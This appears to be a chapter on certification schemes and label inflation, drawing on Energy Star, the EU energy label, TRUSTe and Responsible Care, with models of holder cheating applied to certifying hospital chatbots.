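Energy Star shows what firms do around a threshold when quality is easy to measure. Until April 2008, a typical refrigerator qualified for the label if it used at least 15% less electricity than the federal limit for its type. The requirement then rose to 20%. In *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), the economist Sébastien Houde found that manufacturers in the American refrigerator market offered many models that only just met the requirement, a practice economists call *bunching*, and charged more for certified models.

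Suppose the federal limit for one size of refrigerator is 500 kilowatt-hours a year, so the 15% rule puts the threshold at 425. A model that uses 424 gets the label and one that uses 426 doesn't, although the difference is about 30 cents a year at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A model that uses 320 gets the same label as the one that uses 424 but costs nearly $16 less a year to run. Manufacturers who know that shoppers look for the label have good reason to stop improving efficiency at 424.

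If most labelled models are at the threshold, the label means "about 425", not "well below 425". When the requirement rises to 20%, the threshold falls to 400. A model at 424 then loses its label even though it is no worse than before, and its manufacturer must either improve it or sell it without the premium. Bunching at the threshold lets one decision by the scheme owner move a large part of the market. It also means that an out-of-date threshold holds products back, because manufacturers gain little from going beyond it.

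Shoppers could have avoided the problem by reading the electricity use on the compulsory EnergyGuide label. In *How Consumers Respond to Product Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (2018), Houde found that some shoppers relied heavily on Energy Star and paid little attention to electricity costs, some did the opposite, and others seemed to ignore both. The first group used Energy Star in place of the exact figure, so they might pay extra for the model at 424 and overlook an even more efficient one beside it.

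A hospital buying a chatbot is in a worse position than those shoppers because it usually has no exact figures to compare. Nobody publishes the number of missed emergencies per 1,000 conversations for every chatbot on sale, so the hospital could not check whether the certified products had all stopped at the same score. A refrigerator's owner also pays for the electricity it wastes, so the owner has a reason to care about the difference between 320 and 424. If a chatbot's developer stops at the threshold, most of the resulting harm falls on patients.

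## Why a certificate can come to say less over time

eBay and the EPA changed the meaning of their marks by rewriting the criteria. A mark can also lose meaning while its criteria stay the same, because what buyers learn from it depends on the products without it as well as on those with it. *Label inflation* is a fall over time in what buyers can learn from the same certificate about how its holder compares with the rest of the market.

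### Five causes and their signs

The scheme owner may ease the criteria, or leave them unchanged while products improve. Checks may become less strict, for example because assessors compete for clients. The scheme owner may add a new tier above the old top one. Rival labels may also multiply until buyers can't keep track of them.

The table applies each cause to 100 invented hospital chatbots. At the start, their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold for the mark is 70, the check makes no mistakes, and every chatbot that qualifies has the mark.

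| What happens | Chatbots with the mark | Their average score | Average with no mark | Market average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 85 | 35 | 50 |
| Threshold eased from 70 to 40 | 60 | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Criteria unchanged, weaker products catch up | 50 | 85 | 55 | 70 |
| Check wrongly passes a fifth of those that fall short | 44 | 69 | 35 | 50 |
| New tier added at 85 | 15 | 78 | 35 | 50 |
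| Rival labels multiply | 30 | 85 | 35 | 50 |

If the scheme owner has eased the criteria, some recent holders will fail the old version of the test. To show this, someone has to put the same products through both versions. Comparing the rulebooks isn't enough, because the scheme owner may have changed the test as well as the pass mark, as eBay did in 2016.

If the checks have grown laxer, the rulebook is the same but some certified products fail a retest against it, as 14 of the 44 would here. Retests can also show when this happened. If 5% of the products certified in 2024 fail and 30% of those certified in 2026 do, the checks probably became laxer in between.

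When products improve and the criteria stay the same, every holder passes its retest, so a scheme owner that looks only at holders will find nothing wrong. It will miss the change among chatbots without the mark, whose average has risen from 35 to 55.

The effect of a new top tier on the old mark is easier to miss than the tier itself. When the 15 best chatbots move up, the average of those left behind drops from 85 to 78, although none of them has changed. Rival labels don't change any number in the table, but buyers may pay less extra for the mark or be unable to tell which of several marks is hardest to get.

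The number of holders goes up in three of these cases, but a rising number doesn't prove inflation. Suppose that firms whose chatbots scored between 50 and 70 improve them to earn the mark, and those 20 chatbots now score between 70 and 100. Fifty chatbots then have the mark and average 85, the same as when the weaker products caught up. But the chatbots without it average only 25, so the gap between the two groups widens from 50 points to 60. The holders' lead over the market average slips from 35 points to 30 because the market average has risen. The number of holders can also rise just because more firms apply. If a random half of the 30 qualified firms apply in the first year and the rest in the second, the number of marks doubles and the average holder still scores 85.

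### How to measure label inflation

Over time, researchers can track the share of the market that holds the certificate, how the quality of holders compares with the market average, how much more buyers pay for certified products, and the results of retests.

The certified share of a market, which looks like the easiest figure to get, often depends on an estimate of the market's size. For Energy Star, manufacturers report how many certified products they shipped, and the EPA divides this by an estimate of all American shipments. The share of tablets with the label was 69% in the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Unit Shipment and Market Penetration Report Calendar Year 2022 Summary* and 99% in its *ENERGY STAR Unit Shipment and Market Penetration Report Calendar Year 2023 Summary* (2025), although manufacturers had shipped only 4% more certified tablets. The EPA set the share at 99% because its figure for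 all tablet shipments was lower than the number of certified tablets. The share for geothermal heat pumps rose from 3% to 40% while certified shipments fell slightly, and the EPA attributed the rise to new market data. Neither increase is evidence that the criteria had become too easy or that manufacturers had improved their products.

Comparing certified products with the market average requires test results for products whose makers never applied. The European Union has such results for appliances because its energy label is compulsory and manufacturers must enter every model in a database. A voluntary scheme has only its applicants' results unless it buys and tests other firms' products.

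The price premium reflects what buyers believe, but they may keep paying extra for a certificate out of habit. The premium can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the criteria, such as certified products becoming cheaper to make.

Retesting is the most direct way to check whether holders deserve their certificates. Energy Star's certification bodies report to the EPA twice a year on the products they retest, according to an EPA description of the process, and they must also report the products they reviewed and refused. The EPA can therefore see failures that a public register of holders would not show.

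### The EU energy label

The EU's energy label grades appliances by energy efficiency. Unlike a voluntary certificate, it is mandatory, so sellers can't hide a bad grade by opting out. Even so, its top grades became common. About two-thirds of the refrigerators and washing machines sold in 2006 had an A, according to the European Commission's *Questions and Answers about the rescaled EU energy labels and ecodesign measures*. By 2017, more than 90% had an A+, A++ or A+++. A shopper that year might have thought a plain A was excellent, though machines with that grade were in the least efficient tenth of those sold.

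Two of the five causes acted together. Manufacturers had improved their products to reach better grades and dropped weaker models, partly because EU minimum standards forced them to, and regulators had added grades above the old top. The best class also ranged from A to A+++ depending on the product, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2017) points out, so shoppers might believe that a better class existed than any they could find.

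The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending and policy, reported in 2020 that crowding had made it harder for consumers to tell the best products from the worst and had weakened manufacturers' incentive to innovate. It also saw the crowding as a sign that the policy had worked. The European Commission's *In focus* (2021) made the same point, noting that even the poorest performers on the market were considerably more efficient than when the label began. The label did not cause all of this improvement, because minimum standards were removing the worst products at the same time.

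On 1 March 2021 the EU reset its energy label scale to a plain A to G for refrigerators, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions. The European Commission (2020) had warned that an A+++ refrigerator could become a C, and an A++ dishwasher an E, without using any more energy. The calculation also changed for some products. Washing machine labels used to show energy use per year and now show it per 100 cycles, so the Commission told shoppers not to compare old labels with new ones.

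Under the 2017 law, the Commission must also review a label for a possible reset once it estimates that 30% of units sold are in class A, or 50% in classes A and B, provided it expects the technology to improve further. A new scale must start with no products expected in class A, and the Commission must expect at least ten years to pass before most models reach that class. If the technology is improving faster, the scale must start with no products expected in class A or B. If sales haven't reached either figure after eight years, the Commission must find out why the label has not worked as intended.

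The new scales started out very differently. In 2021, Schischke, Berwald and colleagues found more than 40% of washing machine models in classes A and B, no dishwashers in A, and most televisions in G. The washing machine figure counts models rather than sales, so it doesn't show how close that label was to its 50% trigger. But the washing machine scale was already filling up at the top in its first year, while the television scale gave shoppers little help because most models were at the bottom.

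Setting a scale is difficult partly because the rules take so long to write. The Commission expected them to take three and a half years for each product group, but the auditors found that they took eight years for electronic displays, seven for heaters and six for refrigerators. When the new rules took effect, the most recent market data behind them were three years old for displays and five years old for refrigerators. A related rule required the most common heaters to be at least 86% efficient from 2015, but heaters sold in 2013 already averaged 86%.

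A new scale also does not fix an unrealistic test. The auditors cited a study of earlier test standards, under which laboratories tested refrigerators with the doors shut and no food inside. In the study's small sample, opening the door every 12 hours raised energy use by up to 47%.

### Energy Star's rules and market shares

Energy Star is a pass/fail mark, so when too many products qualify, the EPA mostly responds by raising the threshold. According to ENERGY STAR's public guidance, the EPA generally considers a revision when certified products reach a market share of 50% or more. The guidance also lists other reasons for a revision, including changes in federal minimum standards, advances in technology, product availability, and problems with quality, testing or the savings buyers actually get. For home appliances, a 2009 memorandum allows a review every three years or once the share reaches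 about 35%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*.

The EPA's reports give these shares of American shipments:

| Product | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumidifiers | 90% | 94% |
| Room air cleaners | 86% | 89% |
| Dishwashers | 96% | 67% |
| Refrigerators | 66% | 66% |
| Room air conditioners | 48% | 49% |
| Televisions | 1% | 1% |

Stricter criteria can greatly reduce the share of products that have a label. In 2022, 96% of dishwashers shipped had the ENERGY STAR label, which made it "respectable" in Bénabou and Tirole's sense. New criteria took effect on 19 July 2023, allowing a standard dishwasher at most 240 kilowatt-hours a year and 3.2 gallons of water a cycle, according to ENERGY STAR's *Dishwashers Key Product Criteria*. The share for 2023 fell to 67%. If it stayed at 96% until the change and sales were even through the year, only about a third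 of the dishwashers shipped afterwards had the label.

The share can stay above the trigger for years. Nine in ten dehumidifiers already had the label in 2022, but the next version of the criteria was not due until October 2025. Televisions have the opposite problem. Their share is 1%, so shoppers learn almost nothing from a missing label. The share alone doesn't show whether the criteria are too hard or manufacturers have lost interest.

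Holders can also resist a revision. When the EPA was preparing an earlier set of criteria for windows, manufacturers argued that its proposed limit on heat loss in northern states would require large investments and raise prices until certified windows no longer paid for themselves. The EPA adopted criteria less strict than some had hoped for. One of its staff later noted that the certified share had not fallen notably, though it typically does after a revision, according to NEEA's *ENERGY STAR Windows Doors and Skylights Version 7.0 Evaluation* (2025), a study for an energy-efficiency alliance in the north-western United States. If hardly any holder fails a new version, the scheme owner has probably set the criteria to match what the market already does instead of requiring more.

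### What each remedy costs holders

Manufacturers resist stricter criteria because they have paid to meet the old ones. Suppose a firm spends $600,000 to qualify and the certificate then brings in an extra $25,000 a month. The firm breaks even after 24 months. If the scheme owner raises the threshold after 18 months and the firm can't meet it, the firm has lost $150,000, and others will hesitate before investing in the next version.

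Fixed review dates let firms plan. If reviews come every three years, a firm that qualifies on the first day makes $300,000 before the criteria change. But a firm that qualifies halfway through loses money because it has only 18 months left, so firms would stop applying as the review approached. The interval may also be too long or too short, because products can catch up with the criteria in one year or hardly change in five.

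A market-share trigger adapts to the pace of improvement, but it makes each holder's return depend on its rivals. The first firm to qualify has the longest time to earn its money back, and the firm that pushes the share over the limit has the shortest. A trigger also requires good data. According to ENERGY STAR's *Unit Shipment Data*, partners must report their shipments by 1 March each year, or the agency takes their products off its public list.

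If each certificate expires 36 months after it is issued, every holder gets the same term, so a firm that qualifies halfway through a cycle also makes its $300,000. The disadvantage falls on buyers instead, because for up to three years some products will display a mark they would no longer qualify for.

Dated versions let buyers see which products were certified under older criteria. ENERGY STAR's Most Efficient 2024 designation required a standard dishwasher to use no more than 225 kilowatt-hours a year, 15 fewer than the ordinary label allows. Models recognised during 2024 may keep the designation for as long as they stay on the market, even if the criteria change, so a shopper in 2026 has to notice the year and check whether a "2024" machine would still qualify.

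A reset applies the new criteria to every holder on the same day, so no firm keeps an old A while a better rival has a new C. When the EU reset its energy labels, it eased the change by having manufacturers supply both labels for the four months before the switch, then gave shops 14 working days to replace the labels on display. Firms that spent just enough to reach the old top grade lose the most. Firms that had gone well beyond it can benefit, because the old label didn't show the difference.

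A scheme owner can also retire a mark from a market where it is no longer useful. The EPA's 2022 report listed the Energy Star labels for light bulbs and light fittings as ending on 31 December 2024.

### Why AI certificates may age faster

All these measurements come from appliances. An outsider can't calculate even the market share of Dubai's seal, because the number of holders isn't public.

An AI certificate can also go out of date as attackers learn new ways to get past a system's safeguards. Appliance labels don't have this problem, because a refrigerator that used 320 kilowatt-hours a year when it was tested will use roughly the same amount two years later, whatever anyone invents in the meantime. Suppose a certificate requires a chatbot to resist 95 of 100 standard attacks, and one chatbot resists 97. A year later attackers have found 25 new methods, and the chatbot resists only five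 of them. It still scores 97% on the old test but only 82% on all 125 attacks. The chatbot is now more dangerous to use than on the day it passed, even though neither it nor the criteria have changed and the assessor made no mistake.

A retest against the old criteria would miss new attacks. The scheme owner has to add them to the test within months, which raises the threshold for every holder, whereas the EU needed six to eight years to revise its rules for the appliances that the auditors examined. An AI scheme could set different validity periods for different criteria. Gyeonggi province's committees and lines of responsibility may be much the same in three years, so that part of a certificate could last that long. Six months might be more suitable for a result on resistance to attack.

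High scores on a safety test are hard to interpret for a similar reason. If nearly every chatbot scores 99, developers may have solved the problem, they may have tuned their systems to questions they had already seen, or the test may always have been easy. New questions of the same kind help to distinguish these explanations. If scores stay at 99, developers probably didn't tune their systems to the old questions, and the scheme owner can move on to harder ones. If scores range from 60 to 95, the old test had become of little use to buyers. High scores in mathematics or programming don't show that a chatbot is safe, because they measure what it can do, and a more capable system may also do more harm.

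### The best on the market, or safe enough

A scheme owner could avoid crowding by certifying only the best quarter of the market, as Energy Star does for commercial buildings. This is a *relative* criterion, because whether a product passes depends on how the others perform. An *absolute* criterion sets a level that does not depend on them, such as missing no more than five emergencies in 1,000 conversations.

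A relative criterion can certify unsafe systems and reject safe ones. Suppose a hospital can tolerate a chatbot that misses five emergencies in 1,000. Of the 100 chatbots on sale, the best misses 20 and the 25th best misses 40. A relative scheme that certifies the best 25 would approve only chatbots that miss at least four times as many emergencies as the hospital can tolerate. An absolute scheme with a limit of five would certify none, so the hospital would keep using nurses to answer calls. If all 100 chatbots later improved until none missed more than five, the relative scheme would still reject 75 of them, although any would be safe enough for the hospital.

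A chatbot can earn a relative certificate without improving. If the certificate goes to the best quarter of products, a chatbot ranked 30th of 100 misses it. If 40 worse chatbots then enter the market, the best quarter grows from 25 to 35 products and the chatbot qualifies. The ranking also would not reveal a flaw that all the products share, which is a real possibility when several developers build on the same language model.

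The EU label and most Energy Star product criteria combine the two approaches. They set the threshold in absolute terms, such as kilowatt-hours, and use market share to decide when to change it. This works for refrigerators, where the main worry is that too many products qualify. For AI, a market-share trigger could miss a serious problem. If 10% of chatbots have a certificate and attackers learn to defeat all of the certified ones, the share is still 10% and nothing prompts a review. An AI scheme would also need to review its criteria after incidents and newly discovered attacks, much as the EPA considers quality problems and faults in its tests.

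An absolute criterion requires someone to decide how many missed emergencies are tolerable, and perhaps to admit that no product qualifies. A scheme could handle this by following the EU's rule for fast-moving technology. It could publish a top grade for chatbots safe enough to answer emergency calls without a nurse, leave that grade empty until a product qualifies, and certify today's products in lower grades for less dangerous work.

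## When a scheme enforces itself

A certificate can also lose value because its holders stop doing what they promised. The hospital chatbot firm might pass the emergency test in January and still display the mark in June, after dismissing the staff who investigate failures. A scheme is *self-enforcing* if holders keep to the criteria because the loss of the certificate would outweigh the gain from cheating.

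The idea goes back to *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), in which Klein and Leffler asked how buyers could rely on a promise of quality that no court or government would enforce. The firms in their model place no value on honesty. Buyers can't judge quality before they buy, but they talk to one another, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all its later customers.

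The threat of losing future sales does not keep a firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to what good quality costs, because the firm then earns nothing extra on those sales. Buyers foresee the cheating and pay only for the worst quality. A firm stays honest only if the price is far enough above its costs that the profit on future sales outweighs the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this extra payment to "protection money".

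With a certificate, the extra payment is the label premium, which is what the holder gains from it in price, sales or contracts. Buyers learn of cheating when the certificate is withdrawn, instead of from each other. This matters for AI because a hospital that buys one chatbot in five years hears little about other hospitals' chatbots. Klein and Leffler also find that cheating is a worse problem when purchases are further apart. If a scheme owner removes a chatbot from a public register, every hospital can learn of it on the same day.

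Self-enforcement concerns why holders comply, so it differs from self-assessment, in which applicants do their own checking. Competitors who test each other's products can help a scheme enforce itself by making holders who cheat more likely to lose the certificate. State enforcement adds an outside penalty, such as a fine for false claims, and can keep holders honest even when the certificate is worth very little.

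### The condition for honesty

Suppose the certificate earns its holder a premium of *w* a year, and meeting the criteria costs *c* a year. A holder who cheats earns *w* without paying *c*. Each year, the scheme owner catches a cheat with probability *d* and permanently withdraws the certificate. A payment a year from now is worth *δ* times as much as the same payment today.

An honest holder gains w − c this year and every later year, a stream with a present value of (w − c)/(1 − δ).

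A cheat gains w this year. With chance 1 − d it still has the certificate next year, when it is in the same position as now. The total value of cheating, V, is therefore

V = w + δ(1 − d)V, which gives V = w/(1 − δ + δd)

Honesty pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Rearranged, the condition is

c ≤ w · δd/(1 − δ + δd)

If δ is 0.9 and d is 0.2, the fraction is 0.18/0.28, so honesty pays as long as meeting the criteria costs no more than about 64% of the premium. For example, if the premium is $10,000 a year and meeting the criteria costs $6,000 a year, honesty is worth $40,000 in total and cheating about $35,700, so the holder keeps to the criteria.

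The limit depends heavily on the chance of being caught. The last column of the table adds a 10% chance each year that the government closes the scheme, which lowers δ from 0.9 to 0.81 because next year's premium may never come.

| Chance of catching a cheat each year | Highest cost at which honesty pays, as a share of the premium | The same, if the scheme may close |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 18% |
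| 10% | 47% | 30% |
| 20% | 64% | 46% |
| 50% | 82% | 68% |
| 100% | 90% | 81% |

If a holder spends 60% of its premium on compliance and faces a 20% chance of detection, it will comply in a secure scheme but cheat in one that has a 10% chance of closing each year. The threats to end Energy Star could therefore have weakened manufacturers' reasons to comply while the program was still running. A known closing date is worse. Klein and Leffler point out that a firm has no future sales to lose in its last year, so it will cheat then, and buyers who know this will pay no premium that year. With no premium to lose in the last year, the firm will also cheat the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. If buyers know that the scheme will end but not when, the premium can still keep firms honest.

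Withdrawal must also last. If a cheat could get its certificate back after one year without it, the 64% limit would drop to 15%.

The condition can fail even when everyone would gain from honest firms. In the opening example, careful testing cost a chatbot firm an extra $50,000 per customer, and a hospital valued a careful firm's chatbot $60,000 more than a careless one's. Testing is worth paying for, but it costs 83% of the largest premium a hospital would pay. With a 20% chance of detection, a certified firm would skip the testing. To keep the firm honest, the scheme owner would have to catch at least 56% of cheats each year. Klein and Leffler also recognize that the price needed to guarantee quality may be more than the quality is worth to buyers. MacLeod, who surveyed research on contracts that courts cannot fully enforce, adds that how well repeat purchases work depends greatly on the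 good being sold, and that better law would often do more.

Klein and Leffler argue that new firms do not undercut a lasting premium because buyers distrust a price too low to keep a seller honest. Rivals instead compete by spending on things that would be worthless after a scandal, such as a shop sign or an advertising campaign. This spending works like a deposit that a firm loses if it is caught cheating. The $600,000 that a firm spends to qualify for a certificate could have the same effect if what it buys has no other use.

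### What easing the criteria does to honesty

Now suppose the scheme owner eases the criteria. The holder's premium falls from $10,000 to $5,000 a year because buyers value the mark less, but its cost falls only from $6,000 to $4,000, which is 80% of the new premium. Complying is then worth $10,000 in total to the holder and cheating almost $18,000, so a holder that met the strict criteria will cheat on the easier ones. To prevent this, the scheme owner would have to raise the chance of detection from 20% to about 45%.

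Easing the criteria can also make a cheating holder honest. If the premium is $10,000 and the cost of meeting the strict criteria is $7,000, the holder cheats. If easing lowers the premium to $8,000 and the cost to $4,000, the cost drops from 70% of the premium to 50%, and the holder does better by being honest. The effect depends on whether the premium or the cost falls by the larger proportion.

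The invented markets used earlier to study the threshold give some idea of which is likelier, if the premium follows the quality gap between holders and non-holders. When quality was spread evenly, the gap didn't depend on the threshold, so easing would lower the cost without changing the premium. When a few chatbots were dangerous, easing widened the gap, which gives holders even more reason to be honest. When a few chatbots were excellent, lowering the threshold from 40 hours to 20 narrowed the gap by about a third. In that case, the holder still does better by being honest if the cost halves along with the threshold. But some costs, such as keeping records and hosting assessors, hardly depend on the threshold. If those make up $4,000 of the original $6,000, easing lowers the total only to $5,000 while the premium falls to about $6,800, and the holder cheats.

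When the criteria are loosened, the premium will fall fastest if it comes from buyers with a particular need. A hospital that wants a chatbot for emergency calls may pay a great deal for a certificate that requires 99 correct handovers in 100, and nothing extra for one that requires 90. The firm's logging and investigation would cost about the same under either rule.

Buyers may take years to notice that a scheme has eased its criteria. Until they do, the premium holds up while complying costs less, so holders have a strong reason to comply and retests will show good results. Once buyers notice, the premium falls and holders have less reason to comply. Cheating then makes holders less safe on average, and buyers who notice that will cut the premium again.

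Stricter criteria raise the cost of meeting them and may not raise the premium enough to offset it. When eBay tightened the criteria for its seller badge in 2009, it also increased the rewards for holders. A government that raises a threshold could similarly attach more valuable public contracts to the certificate.

### Energy Star before and after outside checks

For almost two decades, Energy Star relied on something close to self-enforcement. Manufacturers tested their own products, confirmed that they met the criteria and applied the label. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, tried to get the label for products that did not exist. GAO published the results in March 2010.

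The investigators invented four manufacturers, each with a website, a rented mailbox and a mobile phone. Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks and gave them access to its logos before they had submitted any products. The investigators then sought certification for 20 fictitious products, supplying false energy figures that met the criteria. Energy Star certified 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

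One of the 15 was a petrol-powered alarm clock about the size of a small generator. The online system checked only for unusual energy figures, and officials admitted that probably nobody had read the description. A computer monitor was approved in 30 minutes. The picture of a room air cleaner showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips stuck to it. Officials did question a dehumidifier that was 20% more efficient than any on their list, but accepted an email from the invented firm confirming the figure.

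Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an independent third party. Officials contacted the outside body about two of them and rejected both. They certified the third, the air cleaner, without checking the applicant's claim that it met a safety standard. They had not responded about the fourth.

GAO tested the rigour of the check at entry and did not examine what real manufacturers did. The officials replied that tests after sale, competitors and the threat of prosecution kept manufacturers honest. The EPA had tested 172 models in all by the end of 2007, according to its *Integrity Report 2007*, and the label covered more than 40,000 by 2009. Even if the EPA had done all its tests in one year, a cheat's chance of detection would have been about 0.4%, and meeting the criteria would have been more profitable than cheating only if it cost less than about 4% of the premium. The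 warning about prosecution on the application forms cited the wrong part of the US legal code.

Competitors caught some problems. The energy department reached an agreement with LG in 2008 after rivals complained about how the company tested refrigerators, and later ordered it to remove the label from some models. In January 2010 Haier agreed to repair certain freezers for free after an investigation found that a faulty part might have made them use more electricity than Haier had reported. Rivals have a motive to check a refrigerator and the laboratories to do it, but a manufacturer's chance of being caught depended on whether a rival happened to look.

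Two of the invented firms received enquiries from real companies that had found them on the Energy Star list and wanted to buy their products. So the label had commercial value, at least for firms that had only a listing, and a fraudulent firm could get that value at almost no cost or risk.

The rules changed in 2011, when outside bodies began certifying products. *Third-Party Certification Training for EPA-Recognized Certification Bodies* (Vokes and Monahan, 2010) sets out the new rules and lists the GAO investigation among the reasons for them. A recognised laboratory had to test each product before it could carry the label. Every year, the certification bodies had to retest at least 10% of certified products in each category, choosing about half of them at random and buying them off the shelf where possible. A manufacturer could also challenge a rival's product, and the certification body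 would buy the unit before telling the rival.

The reform made cheating harder because an outside body now had to review the test results before a product could carry the label. A manufacturer could still run the test in its own laboratory if the EPA recognised the laboratory or a certification body supervised or witnessed the testing. The reform also raised the yearly chance of detection towards 10%. At 10%, honesty is more profitable than cheating as long as it costs no more than 47% of the premium. The EPA similarly says that outside certification removes the competitive advantage of cheating and preserves the label's value.

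A retested product fails only if it misses the criterion by 5% or more, so a refrigerator with a limit of 425 kilowatt-hours passes at 440. After a failure, the manufacturer loses the label only on that model and its close versions. The condition assumed that a cheat loses everything, so it overstates how much a manufacturer with 50 models has at risk.

EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) reports that the certification bodies tested 1,218 models in 2023 and the EPA disqualified 74, and it puts the compliance rate at 94%. This rate is not an estimate for the whole market because part of the sample was not random. It also cannot show how much the reform achieved without a comparable figure from before 2011.

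Lighting products accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications but only about 130 of the tests, though some of the 45 may have failed in an earlier year. Many brands buy their bulbs from the same few factories. A factory whose name isn't on the box risks little of its reputation, and Klein and Leffler noted that when buyers can't identify who made a product, poor quality hurts the whole industry. From 2013 the EPA made brands test more bulbs from any factory with a bad record. The disqualification rate for compact fluorescent bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*, which gives no figure. A government that certifies chatbots might need a similar rule, because several sellers may build on one developer's language model, and a fault in the model would put all their certificates in doubt.

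### A seal that untrustworthy websites wanted

TRUSTe was a private American organisation that gave websites a privacy seal. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission endorsed such seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether websites with the seal were more trustworthy than those without it.

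Edelman looked up roughly half a million of the most visited websites in data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he served on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also used an isolated computer to install the programs a site offered and search for spyware.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
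| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |

By the same figures, an untrustworthy site was more than twice as likely as a trustworthy one to have TRUSTe's seal, so a buyer who knew this should have trusted a site less on seeing it. One possible explanation is that TRUSTe's members ran complicated sites with more that could go wrong. When Edelman compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, the difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

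TRUSTe's certificate holders had little reason to fear losing the seal. By its own account, TRUSTe had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. By Edelman's yearly figures, about 35 untrustworthy sites had the seal at any time in the early 2000s, so a bad site's chance of losing it was about 0.6% a year. At that rate, honesty pays only if it costs less than about 5% of the premium from holding the seal. There was a premium, since one holder credited the seal with an increase in registrations and hundreds of firms paid to renew each year.

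But many of these sites may not have broken TRUSTe's rules. SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's criteria, and a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still meet them. The result therefore reflects both weak enforcement and a low threshold, and the data can't show how much each contributed. A hospital could have the same problem with a chatbot that met every published criterion about documentation and still gave dangerous advice.

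TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of Edelman's study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements can be true without contradicting Edelman, because they concern the application process, whereas he measured how sites behaved while they held the seal. He kept the finding in the published version.

If the seal was a bad sign, buyers should have learned to ignore it and websites should have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that buyers learn slowly. TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation the first ones had built. His historical figures fit this. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. But he had no records of how sites behaved in earlier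 years and assumed that any site untrustworthy in 2006 always had been. He may therefore have missed early members that had bad practices and later gave them up.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, did better. It was run by the Better Business Bureau, an American network that handles consumer complaints, and required members to belong to a local branch and have a satisfactory complaints record. Only three of its 287 sites (1%) were untrustworthy, though with so few sites the advantage over uncertified ones could be due to chance. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications, issued only 631 certificates and then closed its privacy seal to new applicants. TRUSTe, which was paid by the sites it certified, grew for its first few years and still had over 1,500 members in 2006.

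### A reputation that a whole industry shares

Chemical manufacturers in the United States started Responsible Care in 1989, when the public thought badly of their industry. Members of the trade association promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. Until 2002 the programme had no outside certification and no penalty for members that did nothing.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme to test two views of self-regulation. Supporters expected peer pressure to change how member firms behaved, while critics expected some firms to join for the good name and change nothing. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome even strong peer pressure, and that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions.

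Responsible Care's main reward was a better reputation for the industry, which all members shared. Suppose 100 companies each gain $10,000 a year from that reputation, and each exposed cheat reduces the gain by 1%. A company that cheats saves $6,000 a year in compliance costs. When the public finds out, the cheat loses $100 a year and the other 99 companies lose $9,900 between them. Cheating therefore pays even if the public catches every cheat immediately. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) makes the general point that the industry often bears the cost of a failure that one firm caused.

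A certificate avoids this only if buyers can tell which firms have lost it. If the public hears that "an AI company with the government seal" caused a disaster but doesn't remember which one, all certificate holders are in the same position as the chemical companies.

By 2002 the trade association had introduced a new management system and a compulsory security programme "with third-party verification", a spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). Lenox told the same newspaper that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Members of any scheme might likewise have improved without joining, which is a reason to be careful with claims that they have improved since they joined.

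### Pledges, which nobody can withdraw

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company on what it had publicly done to fulfil them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

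These scores measure public evidence, so a company that did the work and said nothing would score badly. The study found that, two years on, it was still highly uncertain what companies had done. It also found that many commitments were too vague to tell what would count as keeping them, and that the government had set up no way to monitor companies or inform the public.

The high scores don't show that the commitments worked either. Companies that sell the most capable models have their own reasons to test them and publish the results, and they might have done as much without a promise to the White House. The spread from 13% to 83% does show that signing told a buyer very little. Apple and OpenAI had both signed, and a hospital that knew only this could not have told them apart.

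A company that broke these commitments ran almost no risk of being caught, because nobody was responsible for checking. It would also have kept whatever reputation it had gained from signing, because no one could remove it as a signatory. The White House accord of September 2026 requires an outside auditor, which could make violations more likely to be detected, but a company with a bad audit remains a signatory unless someone has the power to remove it.

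A certificate differs from a pledge mainly because one named body can withdraw it from a firm on a particular date. To do that, the body needs criteria precise enough to show that the firm has broken them, such as "hands over 99 of 100 test emergencies" rather than "prioritises safety". The vague wording of the 2023 commitments would have made withdrawal difficult even if the White House had appointed someone to do it. The study found that commitments made in 2024 to combat image-based sexual abuse adopted some of its recommendations.

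A scheme owner must also be willing to withdraw certificates. The chance *d* is the chance of catching a cheat multiplied by the chance of acting on it. If an assessor catches 20% of cheats each year and the government withdraws the certificate in only half of those cases, perhaps because some holders are national champions, *d* is 10%. At that level, the holder that spends 60% of its premium on compliance cheats. Dubai publishes no procedure for withdrawing its AI Seal, so an outsider can't estimate either chance. The seal could still be very valuable because it is linked to government contracts.

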